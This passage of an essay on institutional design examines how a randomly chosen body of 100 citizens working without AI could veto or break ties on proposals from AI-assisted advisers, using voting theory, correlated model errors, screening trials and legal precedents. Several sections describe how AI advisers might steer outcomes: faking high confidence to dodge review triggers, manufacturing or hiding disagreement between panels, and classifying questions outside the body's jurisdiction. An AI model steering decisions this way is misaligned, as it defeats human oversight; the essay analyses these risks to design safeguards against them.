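A tiebreak would let the 100 decide only the questions on which the AI-assisted advisers disagree. Whether that is a good arrangement depends on how often the 100 are right on those questions, and on how often the better-informed advisers agree on a mistake.

### How much weight the body's vote deserves

Suppose several judges vote on a yes-or-no question and some are more reliable than others. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that each vote should have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right. The side with the greater total weight wins.

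The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both answers start out equally likely and a judge who is right 90% of the time votes for one, the odds become 9 to 1 in its favour. If a second, independent judge with the same record agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If he disagrees, the two votes cancel out. Taking logarithms means we can add weights instead of multiplying odds.

Suppose an AI-assisted panel is right 90% of the time and the unassisted body 65%. The panel's weight is 2.20 and the body's is 0.62, so the body should never overrule a single panel or two panels that agree. If two such panels disagree, their weights cancel and the body's vote should decide.

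The body can settle a disagreement even if the panels are not exactly equal. If the second panel is right 85% of the time, its weight is 1.73, and the gap of 0.46 is still small enough for the body to decide. At 80% the gap is 0.81, and the better panel's answer should stand. The formula also gives a reason not to use the trigger in the earlier example, which sent a question to the 100 when five panels split three to two. If the panels are equally good and independent, the majority has a net weight of 2.20, so the body should not intervene.

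If two panels are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time, they disagree 18% of the time, and both are wrong 1% of the time. If the body decides the disagreements and is right in 65% of them, total accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.65 = 0.927. Deciding them by coin flip would give 0.90, the same as using one panel, so the body's tiebreak adds 2.7 percentage points.

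Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, list the assumptions behind the formula: the judges err independently, the two answers start out equally likely, and everyone knows how accurate each judge is. The last assumption is a serious problem for a body that decides few questions with known answers. If the body got 13 of 20 practice questions right, its estimated accuracy would be 65%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 85%.

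### Split questions are the hard ones

Two good panels are most likely to disagree when a question is hard, and the 100 will probably find it hard too. If the 100 are right on only 45% of the splits, total accuracy falls to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.891, which is lower than if a coin toss decided the splits.

The body could have this weakness and still look competent. If it were right on 69% of the questions where the panels agree and 45% of those where they split, its overall accuracy would be 65%. A society should therefore test the body on questions that have divided its advisers.

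Breast screening in the UK uses a tiebreak called arbitration. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. Researchers can check the arbiters' decisions against the cancers that later appear.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used past scans from 50,000 women at two screening centres and had 22 readers review the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the AI arrangement was no worse than two human readers, within a 5% margin. The arbiters overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct recalls. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes some of these as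 cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected. Google developed the system and helped run the study, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the abstract reports the same problem.

An arbiter who cannot see what the AI system detected has little reason to believe it. The 100 would face a similar problem if one panel found a correct but very strange argument. They would also be less prepared to judge it than the arbiters in the study, who were trained to read mammograms.

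More independent advisers would also give the body more work. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one human reader with AI raised the number of arbitration reads from 7,740 to 12,408, although total reading time fell by 32%. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger trial under way, with 700,000 women at 30 sites.

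### Whether the body may read the advisers' arguments

The 100 can hardly choose between two panels without knowing why they disagree. Reading the panels' arguments seems compatible with working without AI, as long as each panel submits a fixed text, every member gets the same texts, and nobody can ask an AI system to explain them. These conditions stop an AI adviser from tailoring its case to each member. A veto already requires members to read a proposal that others wrote with AI advice.

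A fixed text can still mislead its readers. In a similar experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw answers from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using generative AI. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

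Participants with the suggestions got 73% right, and those without got 74%. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, though their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. Some said they took an answer to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would have helped a layperson find the mistake.

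An earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging, because people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions, they found that participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. Participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the AI system knows everything they know.

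These results are discouraging for a body that reviews a single recommendation, but less so for a tiebreak, because members have no reason to defer to either of two panels with equally good records. In another experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a model that was right 75% of the time. They got 69% of answers right, or 73% if they had first read arguments for both answers. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

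Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a tiebreak. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time when two human experts argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was correct half the time. But the experts could quote the story as evidence. Two panels that disagree about permanent ownership of galaxies have no such text, so 84% is probably far too optimistic for moral questions.

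The body should probably vote once before it reads the panels' arguments and again afterwards. If most members changed their minds, a court or the public could at least see how much the arguments had influenced the result.

### When advisers agree on the same mistake

How many mistakes a disagreement trigger misses depends on how independent the advisers are.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although the models came from three different companies, together they provided roughly as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

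If the two panels in the earlier example had the same error correlation, the results would be:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels right | 81% | 86% |
| Panels split | 18% | 7.9% |
| Both panels wrong | 1% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy if a coin decides splits | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if the body decides splits | 92.7% | 91.2% |

The correlation makes the body less useful because fewer than half as many questions reach it, while the mistakes that never reach it become six times as common. Agreement between the two panels is also weaker evidence that they are right, with odds of about 14 to 1 when their errors are correlated, compared with 81 to 1 when they are independent.

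These figures come from models working alone. People on the panels might catch some shared errors, or they might defer to the models as Recchia's participants did.

Shared errors seem to be rarer where answers are easy to check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families and found no unanimous errors on 530 maths problems, but six on 198 difficult science questions. At least four were genuine errors, and each came from an assumption or convention that all the models shared. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 79% of unanimous answers to one set of expert-level medical questions were wrong.

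Questions of judgment are closer to the body's work. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why students went wrong in maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The human consensus could also be wrong, but a society that saw only the models' agreement would not learn that people disagreed with them.

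Advice bought from different companies is not necessarily independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two older models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The weaker models might therefore be more useful for triggering a review than for voting on the answer.

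### Low confidence and unstable answers

A society could also send a question to the body when its advisers report low confidence. This might catch some shared mistakes, but only if the advisers report low confidence when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. When GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, they tended to give it consistently, with average scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only 12 such answers. An adviser trying to steer the decision could also avoid the trigger by reporting high confidence.

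Breast screening is a more successful example of using an AI system's own score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In Sweden's MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan in the AI group. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in this group, compared with 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. More importantly, doctors can learn from later cancers whether the score was reliable, but such feedback is rare for moral questions.

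A third trigger is an answer that changes when someone asks the question differently. This trigger is harder for an adviser to cheat, because the adviser would have to stay consistent across versions it had not seen. But rewording the question would not expose a consistent bias. In one test in *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers they had agreed on. Showing them evidence against their answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong agreed answers, depending on the set of questions, but also 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

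Whether that is good enough depends on how many agreed answers are wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agreed answers are wrong, and the evidence overturns 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones. The body would receive 20 wrong answers and 36 correct ones. If it is right 65% of the time, it would fix 13 of the wrong answers and spoil about 13 of the correct ones, leaving the number of wrong answers about the same. If 300 of the 1,000 were wrong, the body would fix 39 and spoil about 10. This trigger therefore seems worthwhile only on subjects where the advisers often agree on a wrong answer.

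### Manufactured and hidden disagreement

A panel's advisers could also steer it into disagreeing with the other panel so that the question goes to the body. Suppose one panel always supports a certain bad proposal, and the other judges it honestly. If both panels must approve, the proposal passes only if the honest panel mistakenly approves it, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the body breaks ties and approves 35% of bad proposals, the chance of passing rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35, or 41.5%, because the less reliable body decides whenever the honest panel rejects the proposal.

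Disagreement can also disappear before anyone outside notices it. If one panel sees the other's draft, its advisers may steer the panel towards the same answer, either to keep the question away from the 100 or because they found the draft convincing. Each panel should therefore submit a sealed answer before seeing the other's. Sealing would not help if the advisers were copies of the same model, because they could reach the same answer without communicating.

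The society could also send the body a random sample of the questions on which the panels agree, since no adviser could predict which ones it would see. Letting the body overrule the panels on these questions would be unwise, because in the table's correlated case the panels' agreed answers are right about 93% of the time, far more often than the body's. An objection from the body could instead trigger a new review with different advisers.

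### Acting only when the advisers agree

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests instead that governments that hand power to AI might require the leading models, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to agree on a plan first. Human and AI investigators would check that the models were not colluding.

Adelstein proposes this rule to prevent power grabs, and it seems well suited to that. If one company secretly trained its model to favour its own interests, the other models would have no reason to support the plan. The rule is much weaker against shared mistakes, because models can make the same error without colluding. It also gives every participating company something close to a veto, since a company could train its model to object. Adelstein does not say what should happen if the models never agree.

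A deliberative body whose AI-assisted advisers are evenly split can use the House of Commons rule for ties. The Speaker votes only to break a tie and, by a convention dating from the 1860s, does not use that vote to create a majority for change. Where possible, the Speaker votes to let debate continue. Otherwise, the Speaker votes against amending a bill and, at the final stage, against passing it. In April 2019, MPs split 310 to 310 over whether to set aside another day for votes on alternative Brexit plans, and Speaker John Bercow voted against it. The previous tie was in 1993, when MPs appeared to split 317 to 317 on an amendment about European social policy. Speaker Betty Boothroyd voted against the amendment, and a recount later showed that it had lost by one vote.

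The Speaker's rule requires no special competence and is a serious alternative to the tiebreak. Suppose half of all proposals are good and two independent panels each judge 90% of them correctly. The panels will split on 18% of proposals, half of which are good. Rejecting every split proposal, as the rule does, wrongly rejects 9% of all proposals but wrongly approves none. If the body decides the splits instead and is right 65% of the time, it wrongly rejects 3.15% of all proposals and wrongly approves another 3.15%.

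The body does better only if a wrong approval is less than 1.86 times as bad as a wrong rejection, 1.86 being the body's odds of being right (0.65/0.35). In the weighted vote, a ratio of 1.86 adds 0.62 to the side of rejection, which is just enough to cancel the body's approval. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, covers such cases, in which the best rule may be biased towards one answer.

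This is a strong argument against a tiebreak on irreversible proposals. Anyone who thinks that wrongly approving a permanent division of the galaxies is even twice as bad as wrongly rejecting one should want a split between the panels to count as a rejection. The tiebreak fits better where both mistakes are about equally bad, such as a choice between two temporary bans on launches when the society has already decided to impose one.

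The Speaker's rule is also a poor choice if the default is getting worse. A wrong rejection may then do as much harm as a wrong approval, and the society would benefit from any judge that is right more often than a coin flip. The society could let the body approve a proposal on which the panels disagree for a limited time, say five years, and require the panels to agree before it becomes permanent.

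## Which questions the body should decide

A constitution that gives the 100 a veto, an advisory role or a tiebreaking vote must also specify which questions that power covers. It could give them questions of value and leave the facts to the assisted process. It could send them every irreversible proposal, or every proposal that imposes serious costs on people who had no say in it. Or it could let them examine any question, but only to check how the assisted process reached its conclusion. The permanent division of space is a hard case for all four rules.

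### Values for the body, facts for the assisted process

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012, in *Deliberative Systems*) argues that citizens should choose society's basic aims, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. These aims are everything citizens value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. Christiano thinks people learn about values and their own interests from everyday life, whereas understanding economic policy is a full-time job. He also thinks the choice of aims reflects the interests of particular groups more than scientific theories do, so people lose more when others choose the aims without them.

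Robin Hanson, who objected to the long reflection, proposes a more mechanical version in *Futarchy*, which he describes as voting on values but betting on beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if a policy passes and if it doesn't, and the policy becomes law when their bets clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

For space, the 100 might decide that everyone should have enough energy for a very long life, that nobody should have to sell a claim out of poverty, and how much of one aim they would give up for the other. The assisted process would then look for the division that best meets those aims. This arrangement is attractive because the gap in knowledge between the two groups is widest on questions like how fast probes can travel. Hanson's markets would be hard to use, though, because the results needed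 to settle bets on dividing the galaxies may take millions of years to appear.

Christiano's scheme also needs somebody to notice when the experts stop pursuing the citizens' aims. He relies partly on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. For example, an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to voters. He also relies on rival parties' experts to expose each other's mistakes. Both safeguards would be weaker with AI advisers, because there may be nobody who understands the AI's advice well enough to start explaining it to others, and rival parties may consult the same few models.

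### Choosing which harms to count

The usual objection to this split is that facts and values are hard to separate. For example, the assisted process might report as a fact that its division leaves no claimant worse off. To reach that finding, somebody had to decide that "worse off" means having less energy than today, rather than dying much sooner than one's neighbours, and that digital minds and people born later are not claimants. The 100 were supposed to make these choices, but they would receive them as findings of fact.

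Uncertainty causes a similar problem, which philosophers call inductive risk. According to Rivelli (2025) in *AIMED*, accepting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence involves judging which mistake would be worse. Suppose the AI advisers estimate a 4% chance that early claimants could shut everyone else out for good. If wrongly calling the division safe is ten times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, the process should call it safe, because the risk is below the limit of 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 50 times as bad, the limit falls to 1/51, or about 2%, and the process should call the division unsafe on the same evidence.

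The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Richard Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid making value judgments by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do. That is a good rule for the assisted process, which should report a 4% risk to the 100 as "4%", not as "safe". But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 4% has accepted that 4% is the right number. Even when scientists report only probabilities, someone has also chosen which risks to estimate.

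Rivelli would restrict AI to finding options. Human experts supply a guiding principle, and an AI system helps them draft several proposals that make different trade-offs. A committee working without AI then picks or amends one, or sends them all back, and records its reasons. Rivelli argues for this on philosophical grounds and has not tested it. Comparing several proposals would probably reveal some value choices that a single proposal hides, but not the ones that all the proposals share.

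In 1967 the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a body that would decide only questions of fact, which became known as the science court. Scientists from neighbouring fields would judge while advocates for each side cross-examined each other. The judges would publish what they thought the evidence established and say nothing about policy. In 1976 a presidential task force recommended testing the idea. Minnesota's governor then suggested a science court for a dispute between farmers and the builders of a high-voltage power line, but the farmers wanted to argue about more than the health risks, and the court never met.

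A hearing like this would help test the assisted process's forecasts before the 100 rely on them. The 100 should write the list of questions for the hearing, because otherwise whoever wrote it would choose which harms to count.

### NICE's Citizens Council

Britain has tried giving a lay body only questions of value. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It compares them by cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002. According to *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019), NICE accepted that neither it nor its committees had any particular legitimacy to determine the public's values.

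According to Participedia, the council had 30 members who served three-year terms. They met in the style of a citizens' jury to answer, in NICE's words, "a question set by NICE", and reported to the institute's board.

Members of the NICE Citizens Council could give clear answers. They voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account (NICE Citizens Council, 2008). They also voted on what would justify paying more than the usual limit for a treatment. The council's *Departing from the threshold* reports that no one voted for "the stakeholders happen to be highly persuasive" as a justification, which is encouraging for a body meant to resist steering.

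But the members went beyond the questions assigned to them. They asked for a "thoughtful and penetrating review" of the QALY and the questionnaire behind it, because they wanted a measure that took more account of social life and of people who had lived with the conditions. The request was reasonable for a values body, since the measure helps determine whose suffering counts.

NICE came to settle more value questions in its technical methods. Charlton found that it had increasingly standardised on one health questionnaire, which critics say does not treat mental and physical health equally. In 1999 its committees could consider a treatment's effect on economic productivity, but later rules excluded it. Her study concludes that such changes stopped the committees from making several value judgements themselves.

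The council's work helped NICE write 13 ethical principles in 2005, but according to *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health*, the values in NICE's decisions were ultimately those its board endorsed. From 2009, fixed rules increasingly replaced the principles. When Charlton wrote in 2019, the council had not met since 2015.

The NICE Citizens Council had little control over what happened to its answers, as its work on the "rule of rescue" shows. The term refers to the urge to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever the cost. Members thought the term was ambiguous and replaced it with "exceptional case". The council's *Rule of rescue* records that 21 of 27 members then opposed ruling out such treatment completely. NICE later said it could not apply the rule.

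Yet Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, found that NICE's programme for very rare diseases acted consistently with the rule. The programme would pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, compared with the usual £20,000 to £30,000, and had recommended all 13 drugs it had assessed. Charlton estimates that other patients lose between 6 and 60 QALYs for each QALY gained at those prices. NICE may have had good reasons for this, but she found that it never fully stated them.

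General questions may also be a poor way to find out what people value. *Reframing citizen deliberation* (2022), a chapter from a study first printed in 2006, says that NICE found uses for the council's first four reports, but that anyone looking in them for a reasoned account of citizens' values would be disappointed. The 100 would probably learn more about their view of ownership by comparing two actual divisions of space than by debating property in the abstract. So a body that decides values should also see the proposals and be able to question the measures behind them.

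### Irreversible proposals

A rule based on irreversibility avoids the argument over facts and values, because the 100 would judge the whole of any proposal that a later society could not undo. It also fits the reason for having a veto, since wrong approvals do the most damage when nobody can correct them. American environmental law uses a similar test, but it only requires federal agencies to disclose any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources that a project would involve.

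The permanent division of space obviously qualifies, but a 50-year lease is less clear. Although the land formally returns to the society when the lease ends, a leaseholder could launch self-copying probes in the first year, and nobody could call them back. The test therefore has to cover what a proposal allows people to do, whatever the proposal is called. That requires a forecast, which the assisted process will usually make.

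Almost every decision is irreversible in some small way, so the rule needs a minimum size. Proposers can then avoid review by splitting a large proposal into small ones. If the body reviewed only grants of at least 1% of the reachable galaxies, 60 grants of 0.9% would give away 54% of them without review. American highway builders once divided roads into segments to avoid environmental review, and courts often stopped them. The constitution should count related grants together toward the minimum.

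The gradual change that worries Hanson is harder to cover, because no trigger that depends on a proposal can detect it. The body could have the right, perhaps once every few years, to name a trend and require the assisted process to put forward a proposal about it.

### Who bears the cost

Another way to draw the boundary is to ask who would be harmed. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the communities most exposed to harm a veto over military and other harmful uses of AI research. The veto would apply only when a case crossed a threshold fixed in advance, such as credible military integration or surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. The proposal also includes appeals and protection from retaliation.

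Fixed thresholds prevent a body from gradually extending its power to everything it dislikes, and they let proposers know beforehand which proposals it will review. But the thresholds cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, and people can still argue about words like "credible". A constitution written today might list the loss of a home or a livelihood but not being copied without consent.

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model, but the model is not evidence that the veto works. Its harm score starts at 100 and falls in proportion to the product of ethics review, enforceability of responsibility and institutional restraint. Without a veto, a chain of six actors has an enforceability of 0.95⁵/6, or about 0.13, and the model's default settings imply a restraint of 0.15. Harm therefore stays at about 98 even with full ethics review.

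With a veto, the model sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto is supposed to enforce. If that level is 0.9, harm falls to 10, but it would be 88 if enforceability stayed at 0.13. So nearly all of the benefit comes from assuming that the veto is perfectly enforceable. The harm score also leaves out the loss from blocking useful research.

In the United States, research ethics boards can stop a study on human subjects before it begins. But their authority covers only risks to the participants, not harm to outsiders or what others later do with the results. A deliberative body set up to consider harm to one group may likewise overlook harm to everyone else.

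For the division of space, a rule based on losses addresses the right concern but doesn't help much in deciding who should vote. The people with most to lose include those not yet born, and a lottery cannot pick them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends partly on what is decided, so nobody can use the outcome to settle who may vote on it. He thought that a serious attempt to include everyone affected would mean including practically everyone. The rule therefore works better for choosing which proposals go to the 100 than for choosing the members. It could send them any proposal that imposes a serious loss on people with no vote in the assisted process, even if the loss is reversible.

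### Checking reasons or redoing the judgment

Judges who review expert agencies know much less about the subject than the regulators do. American courts therefore review an agency's findings and policy choices mostly by checking whether it considered the important issues and gave a rational explanation. They do not ask what they would have decided themselves.

In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test to the Reagan administration's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had argued that drivers would detach the belts. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags alone. The justices sent the matter back without deciding whether airbags were worth the money, and the agency issued a new rule the following year.

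In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, two judges on a federal appeals court disagreed about how closely courts should check an agency's technical decisions. David Bazelon thought judges who did not understand the science should insist on good procedure and leave the substance alone. Harold Leventhal, who had written the Dow Chemical opinion on juries, thought judges had to learn enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning was coherent.

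On Bazelon's approach, the 100 would ask whether the assisted process published its data, answered its critics and considered a division that expires. They could do this well, but it would do little against steering, because an AI adviser can supply a flawless record for a bad proposal as easily as for a good one. On Leventhal's approach, they would also ask whether the answers made sense, which protects them better but makes the gap in knowledge a problem again. Under either approach, they could find that the process had carefully considered permanent ownership and still think it was wrong, and a purely procedural body could not act on that objection.

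### What *Loper Bright* changed

American judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when an agency has already interpreted it. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still learn from the agency's view, and they must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency. The test for an agency's factual findings did not change.

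The standard of review can greatly affect how often an agency wins in court. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agency won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* deference and about 39% when it decided the question afresh. The gap overstates the effect of the standard because the courts used the two standards in different kinds of cases.

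The early effects of *Loper Bright* are mixed. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on it to strike down federal net neutrality rules, although another court had upheld similar rules under *Chevron*. But that July a judge in Rhode Island reconsidered the herring rule without deferring to the agency and upheld it. In a May 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how far an environmental review must go, which it treated as a matter of the agency's judgment rather than the law's meaning. It is hard to find a reliable estimate of how many more cases agencies now lose.

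Law is hard to separate from expertise, just as facts are hard to separate from values. In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological medicines. The question is about the meaning of a word, but few judges could answer it without a biochemist's help.

The unassisted body could still borrow the idea of applying different standards to different parts of one proposal. Suppose the constitution forbids any division that "permanently excludes" later generations. The 100 could decide for themselves what counts as exclusion, but accept any well-supported forecast of how fast probes will travel. This seems better than classifying the whole proposal as a question of fact or of value, because it involves both.

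### A council that selects but does not draft

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that the United States give questions of value to a lay body and questions of fact to a technical agency. The lay body, a council of 100 randomly selected citizens, would choose three AI constitutions, the documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts, but could ignore them all if it gave up that business. Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. Frazier does not say that they would work without AI.

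The council would select from existing drafts. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, would analyse the drafts, test models trained on them and recommend a review if AI capabilities changed, but it would not select one.

Choosing among drafts is a sensible task for people with limited time, and because of the signature route, neither the companies nor the agency controls the whole pool. Later councils could also amend or replace a constitution. However, CAISI would check that no draft lacked key components or posed "undue risks", and deciding how much risk is undue is a value judgment. The agency would probably also help compile and vet the council's briefing. An official who sincerely believed that caution was a technical matter could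 narrow the options considerably before the council saw them.

Letting companies pick any of the three also weakens the council's choice. If members strongly preferred two of the constitutions and added the third for variety, every company could adopt the third. To avoid this, the council would have to choose three that it found equally acceptable, and those might barely differ.

### Who decides what the body may decide

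Whatever boundary the constitution draws, somebody has to apply it to each proposal. If the assisted process applies it, it can keep a question from the 100 by classifying it as factual, reversible or harmless. In the worked example, the body rejected 65% of the bad proposals it saw. If the process classified half of the bad proposals as outside the body's jurisdiction, the body would reject only 32.5% of all bad proposals. A process that was being steered might classify all of them as outside its jurisdiction.

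Letting the body decide what counts as irreversible has the opposite risk. A majority that disliked a tax or a building plan could declare it irreversible, and over time the 100 might become a second legislature with no time left for the division of space.

Britain gives a similar decision to one officer, the Speaker of the Commons, who certifies which bills are money bills. The Lords can hardly delay these bills, and no court may question the certificate. Although the Speaker belongs to the chamber that gains from a broad definition, Speakers have refused to certify many of the government's annual finance bills because the bills also covered other matters. That record depends on a strong tradition of neutrality, which a new institution would not have.

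In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson's longer paper on his betting scheme, courts can strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. A court is probably also the best choice to decide which proposals go to the unassisted body, but only if its judges decide these cases without AI. Otherwise the same AI advisers could steer both a proposal and the ruling that keeps it from the body.

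The rules should also favour review when it is unclear whether the body should decide a question. For example, 30 of the 100 members could be enough to claim a question for the body, which would put the proposal on hold while the court decided within a month whether they were right. A mistaken claim would delay the proposal by at most a month, but if a question were wrongly excluded, a permanent division of the galaxies could go through without the body ever seeing it. If members made too many bad claims, the court could raise the number required.

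Even a body with secure jurisdiction can lose much of its power to whoever words the question. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said it should. He asked others whether the country should allow them, and 75% said it should not. The two questions describe nearly the same policy, but support for a ban differed by 21 percentage points. Deliberation might reduce an effect like this, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

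The assisted process could describe the same division of the galaxies to the 100 in two ways. It could ask whether every person should have a share that nobody can take away, or whether people alive today should own the galaxies forever, whatever later generations think. In Britain, the Electoral Commission tests the wording of referendum questions. In 2015 it advised against asking whether the country should "remain" in the European Union, because that mentioned only one of the options, and the government accepted its alternative.

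An independent office could do the same for the unassisted body by testing each question on people outside it. The 100 should also be able to rewrite a question by majority vote before they answer it, as NICE's council did with the rule of rescue. The rules should then bind the assisted process to their answer to the rewritten question. Otherwise, those running the process could disregard that answer and proceed with the original question.

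## How a power of review becomes a formality

A body with a veto and secure jurisdiction can still lose its influence without anyone voting to abolish it. The decline would probably be gradual, and each step would seem reasonable to the people taking it.

### How the decline would go

When the assisted process approves fewer bad proposals, a larger share of the body's vetoes are mistakes, even if the 100 are just as careful. In the earlier worked example without steering, the process approved 10% of bad proposals, and 78.5% of the body's vetoes blocked good ones. If better advisers cut that 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, about 95% of the vetoes block good proposals.

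A correct veto is also hard to recognise. If the 100 block a division of space that would have ended badly, people never see the harm that was avoided, only the loss of the benefits that the assisted process had forecast. New members will have heard about past vetoes mainly as errors.

Members also have a selfish reason to defer. A member who approves a bad proposal has made the same mistake as all the expert advisers, but one who helps to veto a good proposal shares the blame with only a few dozen people. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a similar pattern among bail judges, who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation that fits the results is that judges suffer less for a mistake if they were following a recommendation.

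Once members defer, vetoes become rare, and a rare veto looks like an abuse. If the body rejected a proposal after 30 years of approvals, the proposal's supporters could say that custom had turned the body's vote into a ceremony, and the members would have no recent veto to cite in reply.

### Royal assent and Canadian disallowance

William III refused royal assent to five public bills in the 1690s. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse it, in March 1708, when a French fleet was heading for Scotland and her ministers feared that a proposed Scottish militia might side with the invaders.

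Ministers with a majority in the Commons came to both write most bills and advise the monarch on whether to approve them, so nobody with standing was likely to advise a refusal. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. Opponents of Irish self-government later urged George V to refuse the bill that the Commons was forcing past the Lords, and he seriously considered doing so. But after two centuries without a refusal, using the power might have endangered the monarchy, and he gave his assent in September 1914.

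Canada's 1867 constitution lets the federal government disallow a provincial law within a year of receiving it, and Ottawa did so 112 times. Some early uses came to look like mistakes. Between 1881 and 1883, Ottawa disallowed an Ontario law three times because it let lumber companies float logs through private improvements on streams. In 1884 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, ruled on the dispute behind the law and sided with the lumberman who wanted to float his logs through. Ontario passed the law again, and Ottawa let it stand.

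Later uses looked selective. From 1937 Ottawa disallowed several Alberta laws on banking and debt, but it left alone a Quebec law that let the province padlock buildings used to spread communism. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1957. Ottawa last disallowed a law in 1943, and in 1981 the Supreme Court noted that the power was still legally available but had fallen into disuse. A 1992 package of constitutional changes would have repealed it, but voters rejected the package, mostly for other reasons, so the power remains in the constitution.

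Few people regret either lapse, because elected politicians and courts took over the work. The main difference for a body that works without AI is that, if its veto lapsed, whoever took over the work would probably use AI advice.

### Pressure to drop the human check

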